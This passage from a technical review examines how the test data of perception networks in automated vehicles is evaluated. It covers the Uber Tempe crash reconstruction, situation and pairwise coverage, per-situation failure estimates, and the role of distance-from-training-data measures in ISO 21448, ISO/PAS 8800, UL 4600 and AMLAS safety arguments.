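Crash investigations avoid this problem because they deal with real roads. The best documented case for this question is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test vehicle hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the software's output.

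| Seconds before impact | What the software reported or did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | It reclassified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Its classification changed several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as unknown again and planned to steer around her |
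| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 | It began to slow the car and sounded an alert |

The perception module therefore detected her. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s and was more than 100 metres away when the radar first detected her. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, it would have needed about 39 metres to stop.

Whenever the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly and wrongly treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Finally, when the software detected the emergency, it waited one second before acting, during which the car travelled almost 20 metres. Uber had added this delay to prevent hard braking after false alarms.

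The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. According to the record, the perception system classified an object inconsistently, and downstream design choices turned that inconsistency into a fatal delay.

The classifications may have kept changing because a person pushing a bicycle at night was unusual for the network, but a familiar, ambiguous shape could equally have caused the changes. The investigators did not publish a measurement of how far the sensor data lay from the training data, so their report does not show that the distance was large. An alarm based on that distance might have helped five seconds before impact, but only if the car had been designed to slow down in response.

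Two recalls of driverless cars also concerned decisions made after detection. In 2024 Waymo recalled 672 cars after one hit a utility pole at low speed in a Phoenix alley. According to Waymo's recall filing, the software had given the pole too low a score for collision damage. In May 2025 Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after a crash in Las Vegas. The software had wrongly predicted the movement of a car that approached from the side and then stopped. Poles and cars are ordinary roadside objects, and the stated faults were in how the software judged or predicted them. As in Tempe, the companies published no measure of distance from the training data.

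Weiss and Tonella mention a crash in which a car did not recognise an overturned truck. An unusual input is a more plausible cause here, because few training images are likely to show a truck on its side. Without a measurement, this too is a guess. The network might instead have failed because the truck's flat roof looked like something familiar, such as pale sky, in which case the image's surprise could have been low.

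Developers could check this for their own crashes if the car had stored its camera images. They would compute the surprise of the images from the last few seconds before impact and compare it with the values from many hours of uneventful driving. The warning would be useful only if the values before the crash were higher than almost all of the uneventful ones and rose early enough for the car to stop.

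## Studies of coverage by described situations

Testers can plan tests from descriptions of road situations that don't mention a network's training data. For example, the Tempe crash happened at night, as a pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. Testers list the attributes that matter on the road, such as weather, light, type of road user, distance and how much of a person is hidden, and divide each into a few values. Situation coverage is the share of the resulting combinations that occur in at least one test.

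*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) proposed situation coverage as a criterion for testing autonomous robots. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), Hawkins and Alexander argue that it can reveal omissions. If a car's software has no rule for overtaking an unusually wide vehicle, code coverage can still be 100%, because there is no line of code for the tests to miss. Testing every written requirement also misses the gap if nobody wrote that requirement. A tester who lists vehicle width as an attribute has to include a wide vehicle. Testers also forget things, but Hawkins and Alexander think they are less likely to forget the same things as the software's designers. They advise against relying on situation coverage alone.

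### Why testers count pairs

Four attributes with five values each give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations. Ten such attributes give almost ten million, too many to record on the road and probably too many to simulate.

Pairwise coverage is a weaker criterion that requires every pair of values from different attributes to occur together in at least one test. Four attributes with five values each form six pairs of attributes, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 150 combinations to cover. Each test covers six of them, so the tester needs at least 25 tests.

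In this case 25 tests are also enough. The tester numbers the values of each attribute from 0 to 4, uses every combination of weather w and light l once, and sets the other two attributes by

distance = (w + l) mod 5

concealment = (w + 2l) mod 5

where "mod 5" means the remainder after division by five. Weather 3 and light 4, for example, go with distance 2 and concealment 1. Every pair of values then occurs exactly once.

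However, these 25 tests cover only 25 of the 125 combinations of weather, light and concealment. If a detector fails only when rain, dusk and a half-hidden pedestrian coincide, the set has a one-in-five chance of including that combination. Three-way coverage would guarantee its inclusion, but requires at least 125 tests.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, generalise this to any number k of attributes and let engineers demand more images for important values. In simplified notation, the coverage of a data set is

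coverage = Σ min(N(c), W(c)) / Σ W(c), both summed over all feasible combinations c of k attributes' values

N(c) is the number of images that show combination c, and W(c) is the number required, usually the product of the weights of the values in c. Images beyond the required number don't count.

In one of their examples, three attributes have three values each, and every value has a weight of 2. Six data points fall into three of the 27 full combinations, which contain three, two and one points respectively. For single attributes (k = 1), coverage is 15/18, or 83%. For pairs (k = 2), each combination needs four points, and coverage is 18/108, or 17%. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the tester states k and the weights.

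With 20 conditions of three values each, there are 3,486,784,401 full combinations but only 1,710 pairs of values. The paper gives 10,260 three-way combinations, which appears to be a mistake, because 1,140 sets of three conditions with 27 combinations each make 30,780. One test covers 190 of the 1,710 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. Ul Haq and colleagues relied on the same reduction when they covered 32 attributes with 90 scenarios.

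Cheng and colleagues also built a tool that repeatedly looks for the combination that would fill the most gaps and creates an image of it in the CARLA simulator. They tried it with six attributes, including weather, the number of lanes and whether a vehicle was ahead. The tool started with five images and reached full pairwise coverage by adding six more. The images were intended for a detector of vehicles ahead, but Cheng and colleagues did not report how often a detector failed on them, so the trial shows only that the tool can fill the gaps.

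### Covered situations against random ones

Hawkins and Alexander tested whether situation coverage helps find faults. Their simulated car followed simple rules, without a neural network, and had to reach a target on a map with junctions, parked cars and moving traffic. They described each map by three distances, such as the one from the start to the target, and divided each into six levels, which gave 216 possible situations.

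One method generated 20,000 maps and ran only those that covered a new situation. The other ran random maps for the same computing time. Over five repetitions, the first method covered an average of about 80% of the situations and the second 36%. Both methods found all seven faults that the researchers had planted in the car's software. On average, each map revealed 5.05 of these faults with the first method and 4.50 with the second.

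In a further series of runs, coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often runs found faults. However, the experiment could hardly have shown a large advantage, because the researchers had chosen faults that were easy to trigger. They did this because about a third of the runs ended in an accident even without a planted fault. They expect situation coverage to do better with more mature software and rarer faults, but did not test this.

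Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated the comparison with a neural network. Their car approached a T-junction in CARLA and used a camera and an existing object detector to brake for one other vehicle. The situations varied in how the two vehicles met (12 ways) and in eight environmental conditions (six levels each). The coverage-guided method favoured the values it had used least. Each method ran 100 simulations without a planted fault and 100 with each of three planted faults.

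| Planted fault | Collisions, random situations | Collisions, coverage-guided situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Detector must be 95% confident | 69 | 58 |
| Car ignores vehicles away from the image centre | 54 | 51 |
| Car brakes only when extremely close | 40 | 37 |

Random selection caused more collisions with every fault, although differences of this size could be due to chance. Tahir and Alexander see the benefit of coverage in more reliable failure rates for each kind of encounter, because it spreads the runs evenly. A random set may contain a situation only once or twice and show a failure rate of 100% for it.

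The failure rates are still very uncertain, because 100 runs over 12 kinds of encounter leave about eight for each. If four of eight runs end in a collision, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 16% to 84%. The method also balances each attribute separately, and 100 runs can cover almost none of the roughly 20 million combinations in the full grid. But collisions did become more common with more water on the road, while friction made little difference. Tahir and Alexander attribute this to the water's effect on the camera images, which an engineer could investigate.

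### Describing the state of the camera

A situation can also include the condition of the sensor. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 influences on a camera image in five groups: manufacturing, ageing, use, environment and interaction with the rest of the car. Each influence has two or three states. A lens scratch, for example, may be absent, tolerable, or bad enough to impair detection.

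They combine the states within each group and remove impossible combinations, which leaves grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows. Each row becomes part of a requirement. For example, a car 50 metres from a crossing might be required to locate the pedestrians on or near the crossing even if the lens has a tolerable scratch.

The five grids have 252 rows in total, but combining them into one would give about 81 million. Because the grids are separate, no row combines a scratched lens with poor light, as scratches are in the use grid and light is in the environment grid. Shahbeigi and colleagues also leave out influences that only delay or drop images, since these do not change what an image shows. For braking, however, several dropped images in a row could matter as much as a blurred one. The proposal includes no data, trained network or experiment, and they leave the choice of the most critical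 rows to future work.

### Choosing images by risk

Developers with a large collection of recordings may be able to examine only a small part of it. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, August 2026) proposes choosing that part by risk. The method defines "slices", which are named groups of images such as night scenes. Each slice has a weight that should rise with severity, exposure, difficulty of detection and the danger that people trust the system too much. An image's score is the sum of the weights of all the slices it belongs to.

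Hüger tried this on 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset with YOLOv8n, a small pedestrian detector. A language model generated candidate slices, and a manual review reduced them to six. The table shows how common each slice was in the whole collection and in two selections of 200 images.

| Slice | Weight | All images | Random selection | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian close to a vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 61.0% |
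| Night or low light | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% | 23.5% | 83.0% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Dense crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

The main result is that "critical failures" occurred in 98.5% of the images with the highest scores and in 34.0% of the random ones. But an image counts as a critical failure only if it belongs to a slice and the detector missed somebody in it. Since 634 of the 1,000 images belong to no slice, a random selection could reach only about 37% even if the detector missed somebody in every image. Roughly nine in ten slice images in the random selection therefore probably contained a miss. Picking slice images at random, without any weights, would probably have produced a critical failure rate above 90%.

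A second problem is that the slices for crowds, small pedestrians and pedestrians near vehicles depend on boxes the detector draws. If the detector misses the only pedestrian in a clear daytime image, the image scores zero and the miss is left out of the result. The detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the high-scoring selection (87.3%) than in the random one (95.5%). Hüger explains that the high-scoring selection contained more images in which the detector had found at least one person. Miss rates this high also make it doubtful that the results apply to a production detector.

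The reporting rule may be more useful than the ranking. It requires developers to state which slices contain too little evidence, which here were night, with two images in the whole collection, and glare, with three. The ranking selected no glare images, partly because Hüger had given glare a lower weight for being rare in the collection. A developer who repeated this approach would collect the least evidence about the conditions that the recordings already lacked.

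### Estimating performance by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, also published in August 2026, estimate a separate success rate for each situation. With their neutral starting assumption, the estimates after r successes and s failures are

success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

They trained a large YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, whose images are labeled with weather and time of day, and tested it on the dataset's validation images. The next table gives the results for detecting people.

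| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The detector missed 17 of the 22 people in fog, which the overall figure doesn't show. With so few people, some of whom may have been in the same image, the true rate in fog could be much higher or lower. But this many misses would be very unlikely if the detector found 65% of people in fog too and the cases were independent.

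CUBICS can combine the separate rates into one, weighted by how often each situation occurs. In this experiment the weights came from BDD100K, so the combined rate was the same 65.3% as before, though with about 21 times the uncertainty. To estimate performance on the road, a developer would have to replace these weights with the share of each situation in the traffic a particular car would meet.

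The method is also sensitive to wrong labels in rare situations. Suppose 1% of the clear daytime results were wrongly labelled as fog at dawn or dusk. The estimated share found in fog would double to about 51%, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, because the formula counts the wrongly labelled cases as evidence. Herd and colleagues conclude from their own tests that wrong labels mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false confidence, but this example suggests that they can also create false confidence.

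Herd and colleagues did not weight misses by severity. They also assumed a constant failure rate within each situation, although misses may cluster in conditions that the labels don't record, such as dark clothing at night.

### Described situations and distance compared

The clearest advantage of described situations is that engineers can name the gaps in coverage. If a test set has no hidden cyclists at dusk, the test team knows what to record or simulate. They can't work that out from learning that no test input has a surprise value between 1.3 and 1.4. A situation grid can also include a cell for familiar but difficult conditions, such as distant pedestrians.

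Frequency and severity are also easier to assign to a described situation than to a surprise interval. Weather records and traffic counts show how often some conditions occur, and a car's speed and distance from a pedestrian largely determine whether it can stop in time. Even if the developer knows what share of operational inputs falls in a surprise interval, that interval may contain pedestrians at both 10 and 80 metres, with very different consequences.

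Multiplying the frequencies of separate conditions can give the wrong frequency for their combination, because some conditions tend to occur together. Suppose 2% of driving is in fog and 10% is at dawn or dusk. Multiplying gives 0.2% for fog at dawn or dusk, but if half of all driving in fog occurs at those times, the correct share is 1%. CUBICS, as Herd and colleagues describe it, multiplies its estimates for separate conditions and so assumes that they are independent.

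Distance measures have an advantage over attribute grids for causes that nobody listed. If no attribute covers clothing, a person in a bulky costume falls into the same cell as any other pedestrian, and the grid can be full even if no test includes such a person. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall estimate does not account for conditions that nobody has thought of. A surprise measure may flag the costume if it appears in a recording and changes the network's internal values, but somebody then has to look at the image to find out what was unusual.

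A grid of situations also stays the same whichever network is in the car. In *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shin (2026) objects that coverage of scenes and scenarios largely treats driving software as a black box, so it can't show whether the tests exercised the software's internal safety mechanisms. Surprise does depend on the network, but it doesn't show whether those mechanisms were exercised either.

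Situation coverage takes more labelling than surprise coverage, which requires no labels, because every test image must be described. A car's log may supply the time of day, and a simulator supplies the whole description, but on real images somebody usually has to judge how much of a pedestrian is hidden. Hüger left out a slice for crosswalks because the available signals did not reliably show which images belonged in it. With either approach, a tester needs further labels to count errors.

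A developer could combine the two by measuring distance within each situation. Suppose a cell for pedestrians on rainy nights contains 300 test images, all from one drive, with surprise values between 0.4 and 0.6. If recordings of other rainy nights range from 0.3 to 1.5, the cell is full but its images are too similar. The developer could then label some of the most surprising recordings and a random sample of the rest, already knowing that the results apply to rainy nights.

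Hüger's formula could do something similar, because it includes an optional term for uncertainty or image quality that could raise an image's score within its slices. The experiment apparently did not use this term, since the reported scores are sums of slice weights. Measuring distance within a situation is hardest, and would be most useful, when training images of that situation are scarce. A developer who compares foggy images only with foggy training images may have too few to tell which are unusual, but comparing them with the whole training set may make all of them look unusual because of the fog.

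## What safety standards and safety arguments can take from distance coverage

A developer who has measured how far the test images lie from the training data still has to decide which claim in the safety case the result should support. It could be a modest claim, that the test images are varied enough, or a strong one, that the car is acceptably safe. ISO 21448 largely leaves this decision to the developer.

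ISO sells the standard for 227 Swiss francs and publishes only a sample, so most public knowledge of its clauses comes from papers. Neither Czarnecki and Kuwajima's overview of the clauses nor Burton's account of the standard mentions a measure of distance from the training data or a required level of coverage for neural network tests.

### Where test evidence enters ISO 21448

In the table below, the tasks follow Czarnecki and Kuwajima's overview. The last column gives the most that distance could plausibly add to each.

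| Clause | Task of the developer | Possible use of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Identify hazards, rate them and set acceptance criteria | None, because these concern harm on the road |
| 7 | Identify functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and estimate how likely they make each hazard | Pick out unusual recordings for engineers to examine |
| 8 | Modify the function if the risk is too high | Suggest images to add to the training data |
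| 9 | Plan verification and validation | Help to choose test images |
| 10 | Test known hazardous scenarios | Check that the images of one scenario vary enough |
| 11 | Search for unknown hazardous scenarios | Decide which recordings to examine first |
| 12 | Evaluate the residual risk | Divide inputs into groups with separate failure rates |
| 13 | Monitor the function in use | Show that inputs have changed since training |

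Clause 6 determines whether a hazard needs further analysis. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that steers on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Its software may mistake a nearby road for the motorway and offer the function there. ISO 26262 puts this hazard in its lowest category, which requires only ordinary quality management. But ISO 21448 requires the developer to assess the residual risk, because someone could be severely injured and the driver might not prevent it. A carmaker therefore can't leave a perception network out of its SOTIF evidence just because ISO 26262 requires no special measures for it.

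The sources disagree about whether the acceptance criteria in clause 6 must be numerical. Burton writes that they must. Abbaspour and colleagues write that they can be qualitative or quantitative, which fits what Putze and colleagues found in the clauses they examined. A qualitative criterion might require risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. If the safety case contains no numerical limit on harm, a coverage percentage may look like the most precise figure in it, even though it doesn't measure risk.

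For clause 7, Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect the sensor input and whether they affect the potential harm. The colour of an obstacle, for example, affects only the camera image, while road friction may affect only the harm. On ice that limits braking to 2 m/s², a car at 15 m/s would need about 64 metres to stop, compared with about 24 in the earlier example. If the ice doesn't show in the camera image, surprise is the same with or without it.

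An unusual input may also be harmless. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch describe a network processing an unfamiliar road sign that requires drivers to stop. If the network misclassifies it as another sign that requires a stop, the car still behaves correctly. Distance might help engineers find the new sign, but they would have to study the car's response to determine whether the sign is a triggering condition.

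Czarnecki and Kuwajima also criticise the standard for lacking concepts to describe errors that become dangerous only in sequence. They would specify a dangerous pattern by, for example, the total time the detector misses an obstacle as the car approaches it. To use surprise here, a developer would have to track it over whole approaches and compare it with how long the detector misses the obstacle, instead of counting the intervals that separate images fill.

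The standard gives little guidance on choosing test data for clauses 9 to 11. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) reports that it requires data sets to be good approximations of the real world but doesn't explain in practical terms how to collect them. A developer may therefore choose images by distance, but has to justify that choice.

### What changed after the 2019 specification

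The 2019 specification already covered machine learning. According to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020), the specification treats a learned model as a black box and suggests methods to improve the model's performance and robustness, as well as runtime monitors.

Inputs from outside the training distribution have been given as an example of the unknown hazardous area, but treating such inputs and unknown scenarios as the same would be too simple. A developer who trained a detector without any snow images knows that snow is missing, so snow is a known scenario far from the training data. An unknown scenario can also consist of familiar images, for example if a pedestrian steps out, turns back and steps out again in a way that confuses the tracking software.

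ISO (2022) states in the foreword to the current text that it reworked the definitions, in particular to clarify the hazard model. Abrecht and colleagues explain that the new clause 13, which covers the period after release, requires developers to check in the field whether their risk estimate was correct and to look for new risks as the surroundings change.

Clause 13 may be the best place for distance measures, because developers can compute them on large amounts of unlabelled field data. Suppose 0.1% of encounters with pedestrians have a higher surprise than any test image in the first month after release, and 0.5% do a year later. The developer knows that something has changed, perhaps the cameras or the clothes people wear. To find out whether the detector now misses more people, the developer still has to label a sample. If an update replaced the network during that year, the developer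 must also recompute the old values with the new network, because otherwise the update alone could explain the change.

### ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and AMLAS

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is a companion to ISO 21448 that covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles. ISO says that it focuses mainly on machine learning and describes properties that can support a safety claim, but does not detail specific methods such as deep neural networks. The first edition, from December 2024, is still current, although ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026.

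An August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on metrics, measurements and thresholds and a separate clause on data, which shows where distance coverage could fit in. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 asks developers to link every AI safety requirement to data set requirements and to trace the links in both directions. If a safety requirement concerns pedestrians in low sun, a data requirement has to state which low-sun images the developer needs. "Cover 95% of surprise intervals" would be a poor data requirement, because nobody could trace it back to a pedestrian, a physical distance or a kind of light. Developers must also have a modified AI system approved again before releasing it.

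The example requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues derive for the hands-off function show how hard it is to set thresholds. The software must correctly decide at least 99% of the time whether the car is on a suitable road, and may make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also produce at least five confidence scores a second. If each score counts as a classification, five a second adds up to 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, while the second requirement allows only one. Abbaspour and colleagues present the list only as a proof of concept, but a real safety case would need a threshold derived from the tolerable risk.

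UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, centres on the safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) cites an interpretation by Hobbs and colleagues that UL 4600 bases product development on the safety case, whereas ISO 26262 can be read as leaving the case until just before release. Developers who gather evidence first tend to build their argument around it. Loba and colleagues note that this bias has already contributed to severe incidents, for example in aviation.

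Distance coverage is especially prone to this problem because calculating it requires no labels. A team may include the figure because it is already available, and only then look for a claim it could support. Loba and colleagues instead want engineers to develop the safety argument and the vehicle together from the start, and to keep revising the argument after release.

AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), gives more help with the argument itself. Loba and colleagues describe it as a process in which developers fill in argument templates with the results of each assurance activity. The templates use the Goal Structuring Notation, which draws claims, the reasoning that connects them and the evidence beneath them as a tree. Sahu and Carlan say that, under this guidance, any safety argument for a learned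 component should include an argument that the test data are adequate. Distance coverage would most naturally belong in that argument. A team that developed automatic pedestrian braking has used AMLAS for a complete safety case.

### A short safety argument

The low-sun example from ISO 21448's chain of probabilities can serve as a hypothetical safety argument. The developer starts from a tolerable rate of serious injury and calculates that the camera may persistently miss a pedestrian in at most 1 in 4,000 low-sun encounters.

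| Claim | Evidence or supporting claims |
|---|---|
| A. The residual risk to pedestrians in low sun meets the acceptance criterion | Claims B, C and E |
| B. The criterion is met if the detector persistently misses a pedestrian in at most 0.00025 of encounters | Accident data, braking calculations and radar tests in low sun |
| C. The detector's true rate is at most 0.00025 | 12,000 independent test encounters without a persistent miss, and claim D |
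| D. The test encounters represent the low-sun traffic that customers will meet | Sampling records, comparison with traffic data, distance coverage |
| E. The developer will notice if the risk rises after release | A field monitoring plan |

Distance coverage is only one of three items under claim D. Suppose the developer also has 50,000 unlabelled low-sun encounters from ordinary driving, and for 99.5% of them the surprise value falls in an interval that contains at least one test encounter. This percentage is a better measure than the share of intervals filled, because it reflects how often values in each interval occur on the road.

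However, the uncovered 0.5% of encounters is 20 times the tolerable miss rate. If the detector persistently missed a pedestrian in one in twenty of these encounters, those misses alone would reach the limit.

The gap also casts doubt on claim D, which makes the 99.5% figure strong evidence against the argument it seemed to support. Among 12,000 encounters drawn at random from the same traffic, about 60 should fall into the uncovered intervals. Finding none by chance is practically impossible, so the test set can't be a random sample of this traffic. The developer may have removed difficult recordings, or the two sets may come from different cities.

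The gap weakens claim D much more than complete coverage would support it. The developer could reach 100% by adding one hand-picked encounter to each empty interval, and the test set would still not represent the traffic.

### What would defeat the distance evidence

Even if the tests leave no such gap, distance coverage supports claim D only if several assumptions hold. Each assumption in the table has a test that could refute it.

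| Assumption | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|
| Higher surprise goes with more persistent misses | A labelled random sample shows the same miss rate at low and high surprise |
| Surprise responds to the pedestrian as well as the scenery | Engineers erase a distant pedestrian from an image, and its surprise hardly changes |
| Encounters in the same interval are about equally difficult | Two drives fill the same intervals, but the detector misses far more people on one of them |
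| The unlabelled recordings resemble customers' driving | Recordings from another city contain many values outside the covered intervals |
| The result doesn't depend on convenient settings | Another reasonable layer or upper limit leaves many intervals empty |
| The developer measured the network that will be in the car | A later update gives the same images different surprise values |

The first two tests take little work compared with a full validation campaign, so a developer could run them before including distance in the safety argument. Erasing pedestrians leaves editing traces in the image, so engineers should also erase a few patches of empty road and compare the changes in surprise.

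Claim C may still hold if one of the assumptions fails, because good sampling records could show that the 12,000 encounters are independent and representative without any measure of distance. But if the developer tested only 2,000 encounters and argued that they were enough because they covered every interval, the argument would fail. For a limit of 0.00025, 2,000 encounters without a persistent miss give only 39% confidence, however widely their surprise values are spread.

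Other counter-evidence would defeat the top claim even if all the distance evidence were sound. The radar might fail in low sun more often than the developer assumed, or dazzled drivers might brake later than assumed. Claim B depends on the radar's failure rate and the drivers' braking time, and measuring distance from the camera's training data does not test either.

### Finding gaps in the data

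Sahu and Carlan propose extending a test set by using several data measures in turn, and they think surprise would be a suitable one. The tester uses each measure to find which images the set lacks, adds such images and checks whether performance falls. A fall suggests that the new images have exposed a weakness.

The researchers tried the process with other measures on a network that finds railway tracks. The test set already covered 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.71%. But when the researchers added artificial fog to the images, the average IoU fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. The near-complete coverage had not revealed this weakness because the weather labels included only sun, rain and cloud.

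A distance measure might have flagged fog without a label for it, but only if the railway's recordings included some foggy images. To find conditions missing from the recordings, engineers need weather records, accident reports and people who know the route.

The same study shows that judging new images by the fall in performance can be misleading. A stop-sign recogniser missed 3.33% of the signs in its original test images and 32.6% after the researchers added artificial snow. They also generated images to produce combinations of active neurons that the test set lacked, and the recogniser missed 98.33% of the signs in those. These images caused the largest fall in performance but may be the least informative about driving, because images made to activate particular neurons need not resemble anything on a road. Sahu and Carlan say that testers should check whether artificially attacked images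 could occur in the operational design domain.

### Searching for unknown hazardous scenarios

For clause 11, a developer could have engineers examine the most surprising recordings first. The engineers could learn nothing new from many of these, because dirty lenses, tunnels and damaged files may all have high surprise. To test whether this order helps, the developer should give the same engineers an equal number of randomly chosen recordings and compare how many new hazardous scenarios they find in each group.

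Suppose a fleet has recorded a million encounters. Engineers find 12 new hazardous scenarios in the 1,000 most surprising encounters and three others in 1,000 random ones, with each scenario occurring once. The random sample suggests that scenarios like its three make up about 0.3% of all encounters, whereas the 12 surprising encounters make up only 0.0012% of the fleet's total. Unless the 12 scenarios also occur in less surprising recordings, or cause much more severe harm, fixing how the system handles the other three would probably reduce risk far more.

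A developer could reasonably examine both the surprising recordings and a random sample. The surprising recordings might reveal a rare scenario in which the vehicle would kill several people, which a random sample of this size would almost certainly miss. Neither search would show how many other dangerous scenarios remain undiscovered.

### Estimating residual risk

Distance coverage is hardest to justify as a way to estimate residual risk. Abbaspour and colleagues want developers to translate each AI requirement into a hazard rate, add up the resulting risks and compare the total with a target, for example one undesired event in a million kilometres. If the total is too high, the developers tighten the requirements and measure again. This calculation can combine a false classification rate with the speed of the car and the chance of a collision, but it can't use the share of covered intervals,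 because that share isn't the rate of any event on the road.

Runtime monitors are easier to include in the calculation. Burton uses the term "diagnostic coverage" for the share of a model's errors that safety measures detect during operation. If the detector makes a hazardous error in 0.001 of encounters and a monitor detects 60% of these errors in time for the car to avoid harm, the rate falls to 0.0004. Diagnostic coverage does not measure how many intervals the tests fill, although a distance-based monitor could contribute to it.

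Sahu and Carlan suggest that inputs that pass the monitor but still cause errors could indicate the remaining risk. In their snow test, a monitor that rejects images with unfamiliar patterns of neuron activity reduced the share of stop signs missed to 7.9% among the images it accepted. As with rejected pixels, the car would still need another way to respond to the signs in the rejected images. The risk also depends on how often it snows.

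### How much weight coverage deserves

Burton accepts that measures of a network's internal behaviour, including coverage, can play a part in a safety case. He groups them with studies of a model's weaknesses as one of four categories of evidence. The other three are measured failure rates, safety measures during operation and measures during design. He argues that no single category is normally enough. He also argues that coverage may not directly measure anything that leads to errors, but may increase confidence in other analyses.

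His worked example for pedestrian recognition gives distance an even narrower role. He lists out-of-distribution detection as a measure during operation against false positives caused by a shift in the data, and comparison with other sensors as a measure against missed pedestrians. This is consistent with the fact that a distance computed for each predicted box can't reveal a missed pedestrian.

Abrecht and colleagues give a broader reason to study distance. They treat insufficient coverage of the open world as a safety concern, meaning a source of functional insufficiencies, and argue that continually encountering unfamiliar inputs makes wrong predictions more likely. They consider it an important part of safety engineering to analyse and reduce the gap between the collected data and conditions on the road. This justifies looking for unfamiliar inputs, but a developer would still need evidence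 that a particular distance measure can show when the gap is small enough.

Among the sceptics, Sahu and Carlan state that there is still no indication of how data quality measures help to detect or reduce defects in learned components. They propose using such measures anyway and judging them by the weaknesses they uncover. Loba and colleagues object more generally to piling up evidence, because collecting more documents doesn't produce a valid argument. Burton is closer to the sceptics than his categories suggest, because he requires a clear correlation between the property that a developer measures and the remaining safety-relevant failures.

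A developer who relies on a relationship between surprise coverage and errors for a new network needs fresh evidence of it, because the experiments on ordinary images found almost none. This is arguably a higher standard than developers apply to ordinary software. Mohseni and colleagues note that ISO 26262 uses statement and branch coverage to judge whether unit tests are adequate, and developers don't have to prove a correlation with accidents first. Surprise coverage needs the extra evidence because a weakness in an empty surprise interval may also show up in tests from other intervals, whereas an unexecuted line of code is certainly untested.

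The disagreement comes down to whether coverage can tell good test sets from bad ones. Suppose an assessor considers a detector equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe detector passes the tests 95% of the time. An unsafe one passes 5% of the time if the test set is representative, and 60% of the time if the set contains mostly easy encounters. If the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the set is representative, an unsafe detector has an overall chance of 32.5% of passing. After a pass, the probability that the detector is unsafe is

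0.325 / (0.325 + 0.95) = 25%

If high coverage raised the assessor's confidence in the test set from 50% to 80%, this probability would fall to 14%. Coverage would then be useful even though it does not measure whether the network's answers are correct. But the rise to 80% is justified only if representative test sets reach high coverage more often than unrepresentative ones. If a team can reach high coverage by filling the intervals by hand, both kinds of test set will have it, and the probability should stay at 25%.

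An assessor should therefore give a high coverage figure almost no weight unless the developer has shown such a difference for the network being assessed. A large gap between test and field data deserves more weight, because it can refute a claim that the tests are representative even if nobody knows how distance relates to failures.

### Arguments for end-to-end driving models

Some newer driving systems have no separate perception module. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions and explanations. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for one such model, SimLingo, which drives in the CARLA simulator.

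The safety argument for SimLingo concentrates on instructions from the user. An instruction to reverse may be harmless in an empty car park but deadly if somebody is standing behind the car. The argument therefore uses two templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones, and splits the claims further by nine driving scenarios, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the stated context is the simulator, so the argument doesn't extend to public roads.

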